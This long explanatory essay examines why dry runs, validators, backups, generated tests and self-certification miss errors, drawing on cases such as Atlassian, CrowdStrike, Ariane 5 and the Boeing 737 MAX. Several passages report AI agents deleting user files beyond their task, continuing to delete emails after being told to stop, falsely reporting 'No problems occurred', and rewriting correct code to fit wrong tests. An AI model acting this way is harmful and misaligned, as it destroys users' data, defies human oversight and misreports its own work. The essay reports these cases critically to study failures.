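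Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains why the developers added a server mode for dry runs, which could previously run only on the client. A client dry run skips the server's validation and its admission controllers, which are programs that can reject or alter an incoming request. The server also fills in missing settings and merges the request with whatever already exists, so the result can be hard to predict from the request alone.

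In server mode, the request goes through all of those stages, and the server returns the final object without storing it. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* (2018) specifies that a dry run should fail where the real request would, for example when it tries to create an object that already exists. The command `kubectl diff` shows only the differences between the live object and the dry-run result, which makes an unexpected change easier to spot.

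This mode does test permissions, because Kubernetes applies the same authorisation rules to a dry run as to the real request. The drawback is that anyone allowed to dry-run a deletion is also allowed to carry it out.

For a time, a plain `--dry-run` defaulted to client mode to keep older scripts working. Two operators could therefore both truthfully report a successful dry run, even though the one who had used client mode had tested almost nothing.

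HashiCorp's program Terraform creates, changes and destroys cloud servers, databases and networks to match a set of configuration files. Its dry run is called a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the current state of the existing objects, then compares it with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the two match. Some details are not known until those actions are carried out, so a sample plan from HashiCorp lists a new object's identifier as "known after apply".

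Reading the live objects protects the plan from the fault in the login example, but an operator can switch this step off to save time. Terraform then works from its stored record and ignores changes people have made outside Terraform. HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan could be incomplete or incorrect.

| Rehearsal | What it reads | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
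| Kubernetes, client mode | The operator's request | What kubectl would send | Whether the server would accept it |
| Kubernetes, server mode | The request and the cluster's current objects and rules | Missing permissions, rejections, conflicts, altered settings | What other programs do once the change is stored |
| Terraform plan | The configuration and the live objects | What Terraform would create, change or destroy | Values that exist only afterwards, and later changes by other people |
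| Terraform plan without the live reading | The configuration and Terraform's stored record | Differences between those two | Changes made outside Terraform |

None of these rehearsals tests whether the operator has asked for the right thing. If an engineer accidentally removes a database from the configuration file, a Terraform plan will correctly list the database for destruction. Someone has to notice that line and know that the database is still in use.

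### Changes before the real run

A dry run describes the system as it was when the dry run took place. HashiCorp warns Terraform users that other people's changes can make the final effect differ from an earlier plan, and tells them to check the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later perform exactly the actions listed there.

Whoever writes the clean-up script faces a similar choice, and both options carry a risk. If the script selects its targets afresh in the real run, it may delete accounts the operator never saw, because more accounts will have passed the 365-day mark overnight. If it works from the saved list, it may delete the account of someone who logged in an hour earlier.

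A safer design saves the list and checks each account again just before deleting it, skipping any that no longer qualify. The real run can then delete fewer accounts than the operator approved but never more. The second check needs a live source, however, because every account would qualify again if the check used the broken login table.

Something can still change between the second check and the deletion. Kubernetes closes this gap for updates by giving every stored object a version number. A program replacing an object sends the number it last read, and the server refuses the request if the object has changed since. Nobody has to predict what might change, but the version number covers only that one object. A new payment recorded in a separate billing system would not change the version number of the customer's account.

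### Effects outside the rehearsal

Some consequences of an action begin only after the system stores the change. When someone deletes an object in Kubernetes, the server may first mark it with a deletion time. Other programs detect the mark and start their own clean-up, in no fixed order, and the object disappears when the last one finishes. By default, Kubernetes also deletes objects that depend on the first one. A dry run stores no mark, so none of this work starts.

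The documentation for Knative, a set of tools for running services on Kubernetes, lists similar limits for the server-side dry run. The cluster starts no programs and contacts no external systems, so a service may pass the dry run and later fail to start.

A dry run can also have side effects. Some admission controllers update a quota or make some other change whenever a request arrives. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would trigger such a controller, unless the controller can suppress its side effects during dry runs. For controllers that users add themselves, the server relies on whoever set them up to declare whether they have side effects.

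Ordinary commands on a developer's computer rarely have this kind of protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper about AI agents that work on a user's files, gives the example of an agent that runs `make`, a standard command for building software. A script somewhere in the chain that `make` starts leaks the user's private key and corrupts it. Asking the user to approve the command doesn't help, because neither the user nor the agent can tell from the word `make` which files it will affect. The agent's own report afterwards isn't a reliable check either. The paper mentions an agent that claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

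### Atlassian's 883 sites

Testing on real or realistic data should close some of these gaps, but only if the test includes the part that is wrong. Atlassian, which makes Jira and other workplace software, had an outage that began on April 5, 2022. Its review of the outage (Atlassian, 2022) describes three checks that all missed the same mistake.

Atlassian had bought an app called Insight – Asset Management and built its functions into one of its main products. It then wanted to delete the standalone app from the sites of customers who had installed it. (A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products at one web address.) The engineers had a script that could do this from a list of identifiers, but the team that requested the deletion supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the apps. The script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

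Colleagues had reviewed the script beforehand, but they concentrated on which interface it called and how, and did not check whether the identifiers referred to apps or to sites. The engineers had also run the script in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. The identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not show that they were the wrong kind.

Then they ran it on 30 real customer sites, and it removed the app from each of them without any other effect. A trial like this is in one respect a better test than any dry run, because it includes the side effects. But the identifiers for those 30 sites dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct, so the trial showed that the script worked but did not test the list of 883. If the engineers had taken the 30 sites from that list and checked the result before continuing, the mistake would have destroyed only 30 sites.

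The interface raised no warning because it accepted identifiers for both apps and sites, deleted whichever it was given, and assumed that the caller had supplied the right kind. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alert either, because the sites were deleted through a standard workflow. A customer's support ticket arrived eight minutes after the script started, but the script ran for another fifteen minutes. No customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some were without their products for up to 14 days. Atlassian said it would make all such deletions reversible for a time, and later that year it reported that it had cut the number of services able to delete anything.

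A dry run that only printed the identifiers would probably have caught nothing, since a long list of site identifiers looks much like one of app identifiers. If it had also looked up and printed what each one stood for, the operator would have seen 883 customer sites instead of the 883 copies of an app she expected.

A trial can also be too small. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tested an AI agent on a small inbox, and it worked as intended. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, it started deleting and archiving hundreds of emails when she moved it to her real inbox, and continued after she told it to stop.

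### Two developers' accounts from 2026

Two other cases rest on what the developers themselves posted online, and nobody appears to have verified either independently.

Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, describes how an AI agent deleted his home directory while testing a script meant to prevent accidental deletions. He had asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to stop other agents from filling his disk with temporary files in `/tmp`. When he complained that its solution was too complicated, Fable started a critical review of its own design without being asked. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the reviewer was a new copy of the same model. The review triggered an Anthropic safety filter, which moved the work first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

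Opus 4.8 correctly identified the risk that a link inside `/tmp` might lead a deletion to files elsewhere. It wrote a script meant to delete only things inside `/tmp` and tested it with the home directory as a forbidden target. The two accounts differ on what happened next. According to Guillemot, the test tried to delete the home directory and the script failed to prevent it. According to Tom's Hardware, the script correctly flagged the home directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory anyway. If the Tom's Hardware account is right, the safeguard passed its test, and the damage came from a line of code it did not cover.

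Tom's Hardware speculates that Fable might have caught the clash of names if the filter hadn't switched models. The case also provides little evidence about whether a fresh copy of a model can find its own mistakes, because in Guillemot's account the review began before Opus 4.8 had written the test. The test didn't need the real home directory. An expendable folder with a few dummy files, set up as the forbidden target, would have shown just as well whether the script refused to delete it.

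This kind of mix-up had happened before. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to set the `HOME` variable, which normally holds the home directory's location, to a temporary directory, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had given it full access to their machines and turned off the protections that would have confined it.

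The second account appeared on Reddit in September 2026. The post is no longer there, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation. A developer gave the agent Claude Code eleven repairs to make to software for analysing stock-options data and told it to leave the working files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the software, so it wrote a script to delete that copy.

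The copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to a folder somewhere else. These junctions pointed to the live files. According to the Czech article *AI dostala přístup k počítači* on Centrum.cz, the script was supposed not to follow symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link. The script followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files along with the 7,332 it was meant to delete, in 103 seconds. It also destroyed the stored contents and history in the local Git repository, which might have been used to restore the files. Only an index of 7,221 file paths survived, without the files' contents.

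A dry run of this script might have exposed the error through the number of files listed, but not through their names, because a file reached through a junction can appear under the test copy's name. The total would have been 55,550 files, more than seven times the correct number. To notice this, the developer would have had to know roughly how many files the copy contained, and counting them with a program that followed junctions would have given him the same wrong total.

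### Making a rehearsal informative

The operator learns more from a dry run if she compares its list with something that the selection routine did not produce. One option is to ask a colleague to write a second rule from the purpose of the clean-up, without looking at the script. If the purpose is to remove accounts that nobody wants, the second rule might require that the owner has made no payment, changed no file and contacted nobody at the company for a year. Neither rule has to be perfect:

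```
list_A = the accounts the script would delete
list_B = the accounts that satisfy the second rule
investigate every account in list_A that is not in list_B
```

In the login example, this flags at least the 1,900 accounts that paid last month. The colleague may still overlook the same unusual customers as the script's author, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. Someone who opens a free account every other year to look at old family photographs would satisfy both rules. Using different records helps more than having a different author, because a second rule that also relied on the login table would have approved most of the list. The comparison protects the accounts only if a gate holds the deletion until someone has explained the differences.

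A count from another source takes less work. In the junction case, a record of how many files the agent had put into the test copy would have been enough. But a count can't detect wrong targets if there are the right number of them. At Atlassian, for example, a list with one site identifier per customer site would have been about as long as a list with one app identifier per site.

Examining a few targets by hand would have worked better there, because looking up a single identifier would have shown that it belonged to a site. When only some of the targets are wrong, the sample has to be large enough to include one. If a share $w$ of a long list is wrong, a random sample of $n$ items contains at least one error with probability

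$$1-(1-w)^n.$$

In the login example, $w$ is at least 45%, so ten accounts will almost certainly include a paying customer. If only 1% of the list is wrong, an operator who checks ten accounts will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it.

The sample should be random. If the script sorts the accounts by last login, the first ten will have the oldest logins, and those accounts are the most likely to be abandoned. The operator also has to open each sampled account and look for recent files, messages or payments. If she checks only the date of the last login, she will be reading the broken table again, and all 300 accounts will look abandoned.

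## Why do validators, backups and tests built from one specification pass the same fault?

A dry run repeats a script's mistakes because it runs the same code on the same data. Engineers can avoid that by writing a separate checker based on the *specification*, the statement of what the system is supposed to do. This checker tests whether the system agrees with the specification, so a system that follows a wrong specification will pass. The specification may be a long document, a file that lists data fields, or one programmer's understanding of a sentence.

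### A validator that counted 21 fields

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software uses a sensor that monitors each computer it runs on. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bad memory access can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, an update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crashes to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The update required 21 input values, but the sensor code supplied only 20.

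CrowdStrike can send out new detection rules without changing its sensor's code. Each rule has one pattern for each field of data about an event, and a definitions file lists the fields for each type of rule. In February 2024, the company added a rule type for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definitions file gave this type 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values.

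Analysts wrote the rules in an interface based on the definitions file, and a program called the Content Validator checked the finished rules against the same file. A rule with 21 patterns therefore looked correct at both steps. Neither step compared the file with the sensor. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator, though the validator correctly compared the rules with the definitions. The company later fixed the mismatch by making the sensor supply the 21st value, so the file arguably described what the sensor should do, but it didn't match the sensors customers were running.

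Other tests ran rules through the real sensor code and could have exposed the gap, but the rules in all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st and last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. A separate stress test used a rule that matched every possible value, and the first few rules sent to customers had the wildcard too. CrowdStrike also puts each sensor release through a Microsoft certification program, which tests it with the rule files current at the time. No rule file before July 19 used the 21st field, so certification could not have found the fault either, yet each of these successes made the new rule type look safer.

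One of two new rules released on July 19 had a specific pattern in that field. The validator accepted it. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed.

CrowdStrike first added a check that compares the two counts when the sensor is built. That prevents this mismatch, but only because engineers now know to look for it. CrowdStrike also now tests every new rule before release, then sends it to a small group of machines before a larger one. These two changes should also help against mistakes nobody has thought of, because a crash on a test machine is visible whatever the definitions file contains.

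### A backup that failed first

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby to measure the rocket's position and movement, had shut down within a twentieth of a second of each other. The standby unit did not help because it had the same hardware and ran the same software as the active one, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The standby unit failed first. When the active unit failed too, it sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

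Both units had tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. They hit the same limit because they were measuring the same flight with the same program.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its designers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, whose early trajectory kept the value well within the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

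The calculation was useless by then, because it served to align the instruments on the ground. On Ariane 4 it kept running after lift-off so that engineers could quickly resume a countdown interrupted in its last seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The project kept it for commonality, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

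Testing missed the error because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The supplier tested the units rigorously against environmental conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with the new rocket's flight path. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but used software models in place of the real units, partly because the test electronics could not reproduce the units' precision. The board accepted this argument but thought a less accurate test of the real equipment would have been better. Perkin-Elmer's managers had made the same mistake when they rejected a rough test of Hubble's optics.

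The board also criticised a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". The specification told each unit to shut down its processor after any software exception, which makes sense if a component has broken and a working spare is available. But a software fault also affects an identical spare, so this rule shut down two units with working hardware. The board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates and engineers to presume software faulty until accepted methods had shown it to be correct.

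A backup with different software might have saved the rocket if its programmers had happened to protect the velocity variable. But they would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. To address this, the board recommended that engineers list every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives and check each one against the limits of the equipment. It also recommended that outside reviewers examine the substance of the arguments, rather than just confirm that the verifications were done.

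### One misreading in the function and its test

Every software test needs a rule for deciding which output is right. Engineers call this rule the *test oracle*, and in a simple test it is the expected value. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a literature review, explains that oracles are hard to generate because they must capture what the designers intended, and a program's code shows only what it does.

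Suppose a manager writes a one-sentence requirement for cleaning up old backups. She means that the company should keep three backups for each customer. The programmer takes her to mean three in all, and writes both the function and its tests:

```
requirement:
    Delete backups more than 30 days old,
    but always keep the three newest.

function backups_to_delete(backups):
    keep = the 3 newest backups
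    return every backup more than 30 days old
           that is not in keep

test one_customer:
    customer A has 5 backups, 60 to 80 days old
    expect 2 deletions

test two_customers:
    customer A has 5 backups, 60 to 80 days old
    customer B has 5 backups, 40 to 55 days old
    expect 7 deletions
```

Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. The first test could not have revealed the mistake, because the two readings give the same answer when there is only one customer. The second test's input does trigger the mistake. The function keeps three of B's backups and deletes all of A's, when it should have deleted two from each customer. But the programmer worked out the expected value, 7, from the same misreading, so it matches what the function returns.

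Researchers say that a test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and that it *detects* the fault if the expected value also exposes the difference. The second test triggers the fault without detecting it. If another programmer later corrects the function, the test will fail and make the correction look like the mistake.

### Do a model's tests follow the code or the requirement?

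Automatic test generators had this weakness before language models. Older tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop run a program and record the result as the expected value. These tests help detect later changes, but they rely on the current code being correct. A language model can also read the requirement, so it could in principle do better.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked five models to solve short programming tasks and kept the wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests. Each model then wrote tests for its faulty program. Tests written in the same conversation, just after the code, detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone detected 25%.

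The models seem to have largely ignored the description once they had the code. Tests based on both did only 1.9 percentage points better than tests based on the code alone, while removing the code improved detection by 13.2 points. Detection stayed below the description-only level even when the models were asked to reason first, summarise the code or question their own tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when told to question them and still detected fewer faults than with the description alone.

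Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more, which suggests that their expected values were better. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on one set of tasks using deliberately vague descriptions, which also worked better than showing the model the code. The best setup still missed three in four faults. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so stronger models may detect more.

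*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder trial. It used 6,066 faulty programs written by the same five models, after excluding faults that a quarter or more of the available tests would trigger. Generated tests triggered roughly a third of the remaining faults but detected only 1–2%. When the researchers hid the code and asked for new expected values based on the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. A developer would probably gain less, because the researchers supplied inputs that they knew would trigger the fault. They identified those inputs using a correct solution, which a developer testing new code doesn't have.

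Better reasoning may not help a model that starts from buggy code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only 2.98% of tests generated from buggy code exposed the bug. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to write more bug-finding tests when given corrected code, but more tests that treated the bug as correct behavior when given buggy code.

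### How a wrong test gets into a project

Many test generators keep a new test only if it passes on the current code. This rule is meant to remove broken tests, but it also removes tests that correctly expose a fault, because they fail on the current code too.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the effect on 145 real changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects. They inserted small faults into the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty version, with up to six attempts to make each one pass. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and the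 usual rule of keeping only tests that pass would have discarded them all. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

In one SciPy case, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default values raised an error. The model's test asserted that the call should raise one. A person reading that test would probably have been suspicious.

Charoosaei and colleagues assumed that nobody did read it, and tracked the tests that enforced a fault through up to 49 later changes to each project. By the end, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed with their fault in place. Nearly all the others no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code for other reasons. The projects' own tests eventually exposed 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. These are simulations with machine-made faults, and real developers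 might find more by using the software. They would then have to explain why a correct repair made a test fail.

### Tests from the requirement alone

The evidence so far, including *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), favours hiding the code from whoever writes the expected values. In that study, five models wrote oracles for ten real Java bugs without seeing any code, and the oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the programs. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the buggy code with its repair, so it already covered the point the program got wrong, which real requirements often omit.

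Information about likely bugs helps in a similar way. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), models that received material relevant to each bug wrote tests that caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human tests caught 17.2%. This is the most encouraging result for generated tests, but the comparison is uneven because the human tests were general-purpose and written without such hints.

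Tests written without seeing the code have a different problem, which is that they can reject correct programs. One task in *HumanEval*, a standard set of programming tasks, asks for a function that separates groups of parentheses but does not mention malformed input. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a mid-sized model added its own requirement that malformed input raise an error, so its tests rejected the benchmark's correct solution. About seven in ten of the test suites this model wrote ran properly but contained wrong expected values.

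A false alarm does little harm if a person investigates it, but if a model automatically changes the program until the tests pass, a wrong test can introduce an error into the program. *HoarePrompt* (2025) describes a case in which Llama 3.1 calculated some expected outputs incorrectly, treated the mismatches as bugs, and rewrote a correct program to match the incorrect outputs.

Another option is to have a different model write the tests, but these experiments don't settle how much that helps, because they mostly vary what the model sees, not which model writes the tests. There is some reason to expect only a partial gain. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that errors in model-written programs cluster tightly, while human errors vary much more. Tests made mainly by models missed human bugs far more often than model bugs, and models'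 solutions easily passed the models' own tests.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't make up for this, just as adding gates doesn't help when they all miss the same errors. Ma and colleagues use an approximation in which any number of tests whose verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$ is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent tests, or ten if $\rho$ is 0.1. In their trials on contest problems, detection leveled off below 100%, even though a correct reference solution had calculated every expected output. So even with a perfect oracle, tests miss faults if their inputs are too similar.

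### Properties, inserted faults and second implementations

*Property-based testing* is one way to make tests less dependent on the programmer who wrote the code. The programmer states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool generates many random inputs to look for a counterexample, so the programmer doesn't have to choose inputs and expected values one by one. For the backup function, the properties might be that it never deletes a backup 30 days old or younger and that running it a second time deletes nothing more. The faulty function satisfies both, however many inputs the tool tries.

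A third property would expose the mistake almost immediately: adding backups for customer B must not change which of customer A's backups the function deletes. Testing this only means comparing two runs, so nobody needs to know the right output. Engineers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. According to the research roadmap *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 19% of the work on generating oracles with language models uses these relations, while 58% uses ordinary assertions. But a programmer who believes that the company wants three backups in all would have no reason to write this property, and might think it false. With random generation, the tests no longer depend on the programmer's choice of inputs, but they still depend on the programmer's idea of the right output unless the properties come from elsewhere, such as the fact that every customer may need to restore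 their data.

*Mutation testing* checks the tests. A tool makes small changes to the program and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A mutant that passes every test shows a gap in the tests. If the tool changes "3 newest" to "4 newest" in the backup function, both tests fail. If it changes "more than 30" to "at least 30", both still pass because neither includes a backup exactly 30 days old, so the programmer knows to add a test that does.

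Mutation testing can expose weak tests. In the study of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, the projects' own tests caught 59%, 54% and 16% of the mutants, though the researchers had chosen changes that those tests did not fully cover. But mutation testing treats the existing program as correct, so the backup tests could catch every mutant and still require seven deletions. Small changes to existing lines are also unlikely to reproduce a rule that the programmer left out, such as grouping the backups by customer.

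Inserted faults may also be a poor model of the mistakes that language models make. Earlier research had found that tests which catch inserted faults tend to catch real human ones too, but Hamidi and colleagues did not find this link for faults in model-written code. Test suites chosen to catch as many inserted faults as possible triggered 32.2% of the real faults, while suites chosen only to run every line triggered 32.9%. Ma and colleagues got better results with real mistakes. They showed a model both correct and incorrect human solutions to a problem, and its tests then caught about 91% of wrong programs, though they caught every known wrong program for only about a third of the problems.

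The remaining remedy is to run a separate implementation on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) calls the second program a pseudo-oracle, since it provides an answer for comparison but that answer may be wrong. In one of its examples, the same tests are run on fastjson2, a library for handling data, and on the older fastjson. When a test fails only on fastjson2, a person reviews it as a possible bug.

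If a colleague's version of the backup function kept three backups per customer, it would delete four where the first version deletes seven. The mismatch would show that something was wrong, even if nobody had worked out the right number. If the colleague had misread the sentence too, the versions would agree, as many of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did on the inputs they got wrong. An older version is even less independent when the new one inherits its code. Comparing the inertial software of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have shown almost perfect agreement.

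*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the idea to language models by generating programs and tests separately and discarding tests that conflict with the consensus. This removes tests for invented requirements, such as one that requires a function to sort the original list when the description specifies only that it return a sorted list. It would presumably also remove a correct test if most of the generated programs shared a misreading of the description.

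Replacing tests with formal verification leaves a similar gap. The verifier in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) accepted several programs that would work only if a certain user already existed on the computer, a condition the task description had not mentioned. Its output did state the condition, so a careful user could have noticed it. Of the programs it accepted, 79.8% were correct.

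The programmer could also ask the manager who wrote the requirement whether "always keep the three newest" is right. She will say yes, because she knows what she meant. But if he shows her the ten backups in the second test and asks which to keep, she will pick three for each customer.

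## What is a sign-off worth from the maker, or from someone shown the maker's answer?

The people who make a product usually know it best, so regulators and customers often rely on their word that it meets the requirements. A declaration like this by the maker, or by someone acting for the maker, is a *self-certification*. A dishonest or hurried maker can abuse that trust, but even an honest one is a weak checker, because makers usually judge a product using the same assumptions they used to build it. Neither a formal safety assessment nor a national regulator caught an assumption of this kind in the Boeing 737 MAX.

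### A flight control that relied on one sensor

The MAX was a new version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor showed a value above a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high value, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

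The plane had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right. MCAS again forced the nose down, and all 157 people on board died.

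On both flights the right-hand sensor disagreed with the left, much as Perkin-Elmer's older null corrector had disagreed with the one used to shape Hubble's mirror. The MAX was supposed to warn its pilots of such a disagreement. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the warning did not work on most of the planes and that Boeing kept delivering them after learning this.

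### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. They rated this hazard "major", meaning that it might make the plane harder to control or add to the crew's work. They chose this over the two more serious ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. They expected pilots to see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. If the movement continued, the pilots would follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser and cut the power to its motor.

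Boeing took this assumption from guidance issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and applied it to flight controls on all its models. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing allowed four seconds for a pilot to react to a runaway stabiliser. (JATR, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, was a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.)

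A hazard's rating determines how much protection the design must include. Because Boeing's engineers expected pilots to deal with a mistaken activation of MCAS, they saw no need for it to compare the two sensors. The engineers who assessed the safety of that design accepted it for the same reason, so the check relied on the design team's own assumption that pilots would react almost at once.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but the test made it look sounder than it was. The engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have and watched how pilots responded, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On a real flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor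 the safety analysis considered how all this might affect a crew's ability to work out what was wrong. The test showed how pilots react to a moving stabiliser when nothing else is happening, which was not the situation on either flight that crashed.

A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the plane's previous flight and survived. According to the House committee, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the electric trim. He wasn't flying the plane, which may have made it easier for him to see what was happening. The crew reported several of the alerts to maintenance staff, but not the stabiliser movement or how they had stopped it, so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

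The assumption about pilots also supported other conclusions in the safety analysis, including Boeing's decision that repeated activations were no worse than a single one because the crew would put the plane back in trim after each. Boeing had also analysed a worst case in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That case was already rated "catastrophic", so Boeing didn't revise the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, according to JATR, nobody assessed what MCAS would do if one sensor failed, which was the fault in both accidents. A worst-case analysis normally covers milder cases too, but this one didn't, because MCAS had made the milder case much more dangerous.

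Boeing had some evidence that the assumed four seconds was too short. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a mistaken activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". One session can't establish how quickly pilots react in general, but a test pilot ought to be faster than most. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result and was not required to.

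### Why the FAA let Boeing employees approve Boeing's work

American law allows the FAA to delegate inspections, tests and approvals to qualified private individuals. At Boeing, the FAA had delegated them to an organisation of about 1,500 Boeing employees, some of whom decided on its behalf whether parts of the design met the agency's rules. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes.

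Those numbers are a large part of the case for delegation. An airliner contains thousands of design decisions, and the people who best understand them usually work for the manufacturer. Even if the FAA hired hundreds more engineers, they would have to learn about each design from Boeing, and their knowledge would go out of date as the design changed. JATR points out that most aviation authorities delegate, and that this gives them access to expertise they would otherwise lack. The safety record also supports delegation, since US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in the ten years or so before the review. JATR concluded that extensive delegation doesn't in itself make flying less safe, provided the regulator stays involved and oversees the people it delegates to.

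The FAA did not check MCAS well enough. It initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and later delegated more. At first it kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to review, but it eventually handed those over too. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revised from papers for the previous 737. Even an FAA engineer who read them would have had trouble finding out which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the detailed analysis, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal files.

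The design also changed after Boeing had analysed it. MCAS originally worked only at high speed, but in March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. The safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, but the plane entered service with Revision E. Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and left its rating unchanged, though JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later revisions.

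Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee says it is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the two decisions. The system those officials agreed to leave out of the manual was weaker than the one Boeing later installed, and the pilots who were supposed to correct MCAS errors within seconds did not know the system existed.

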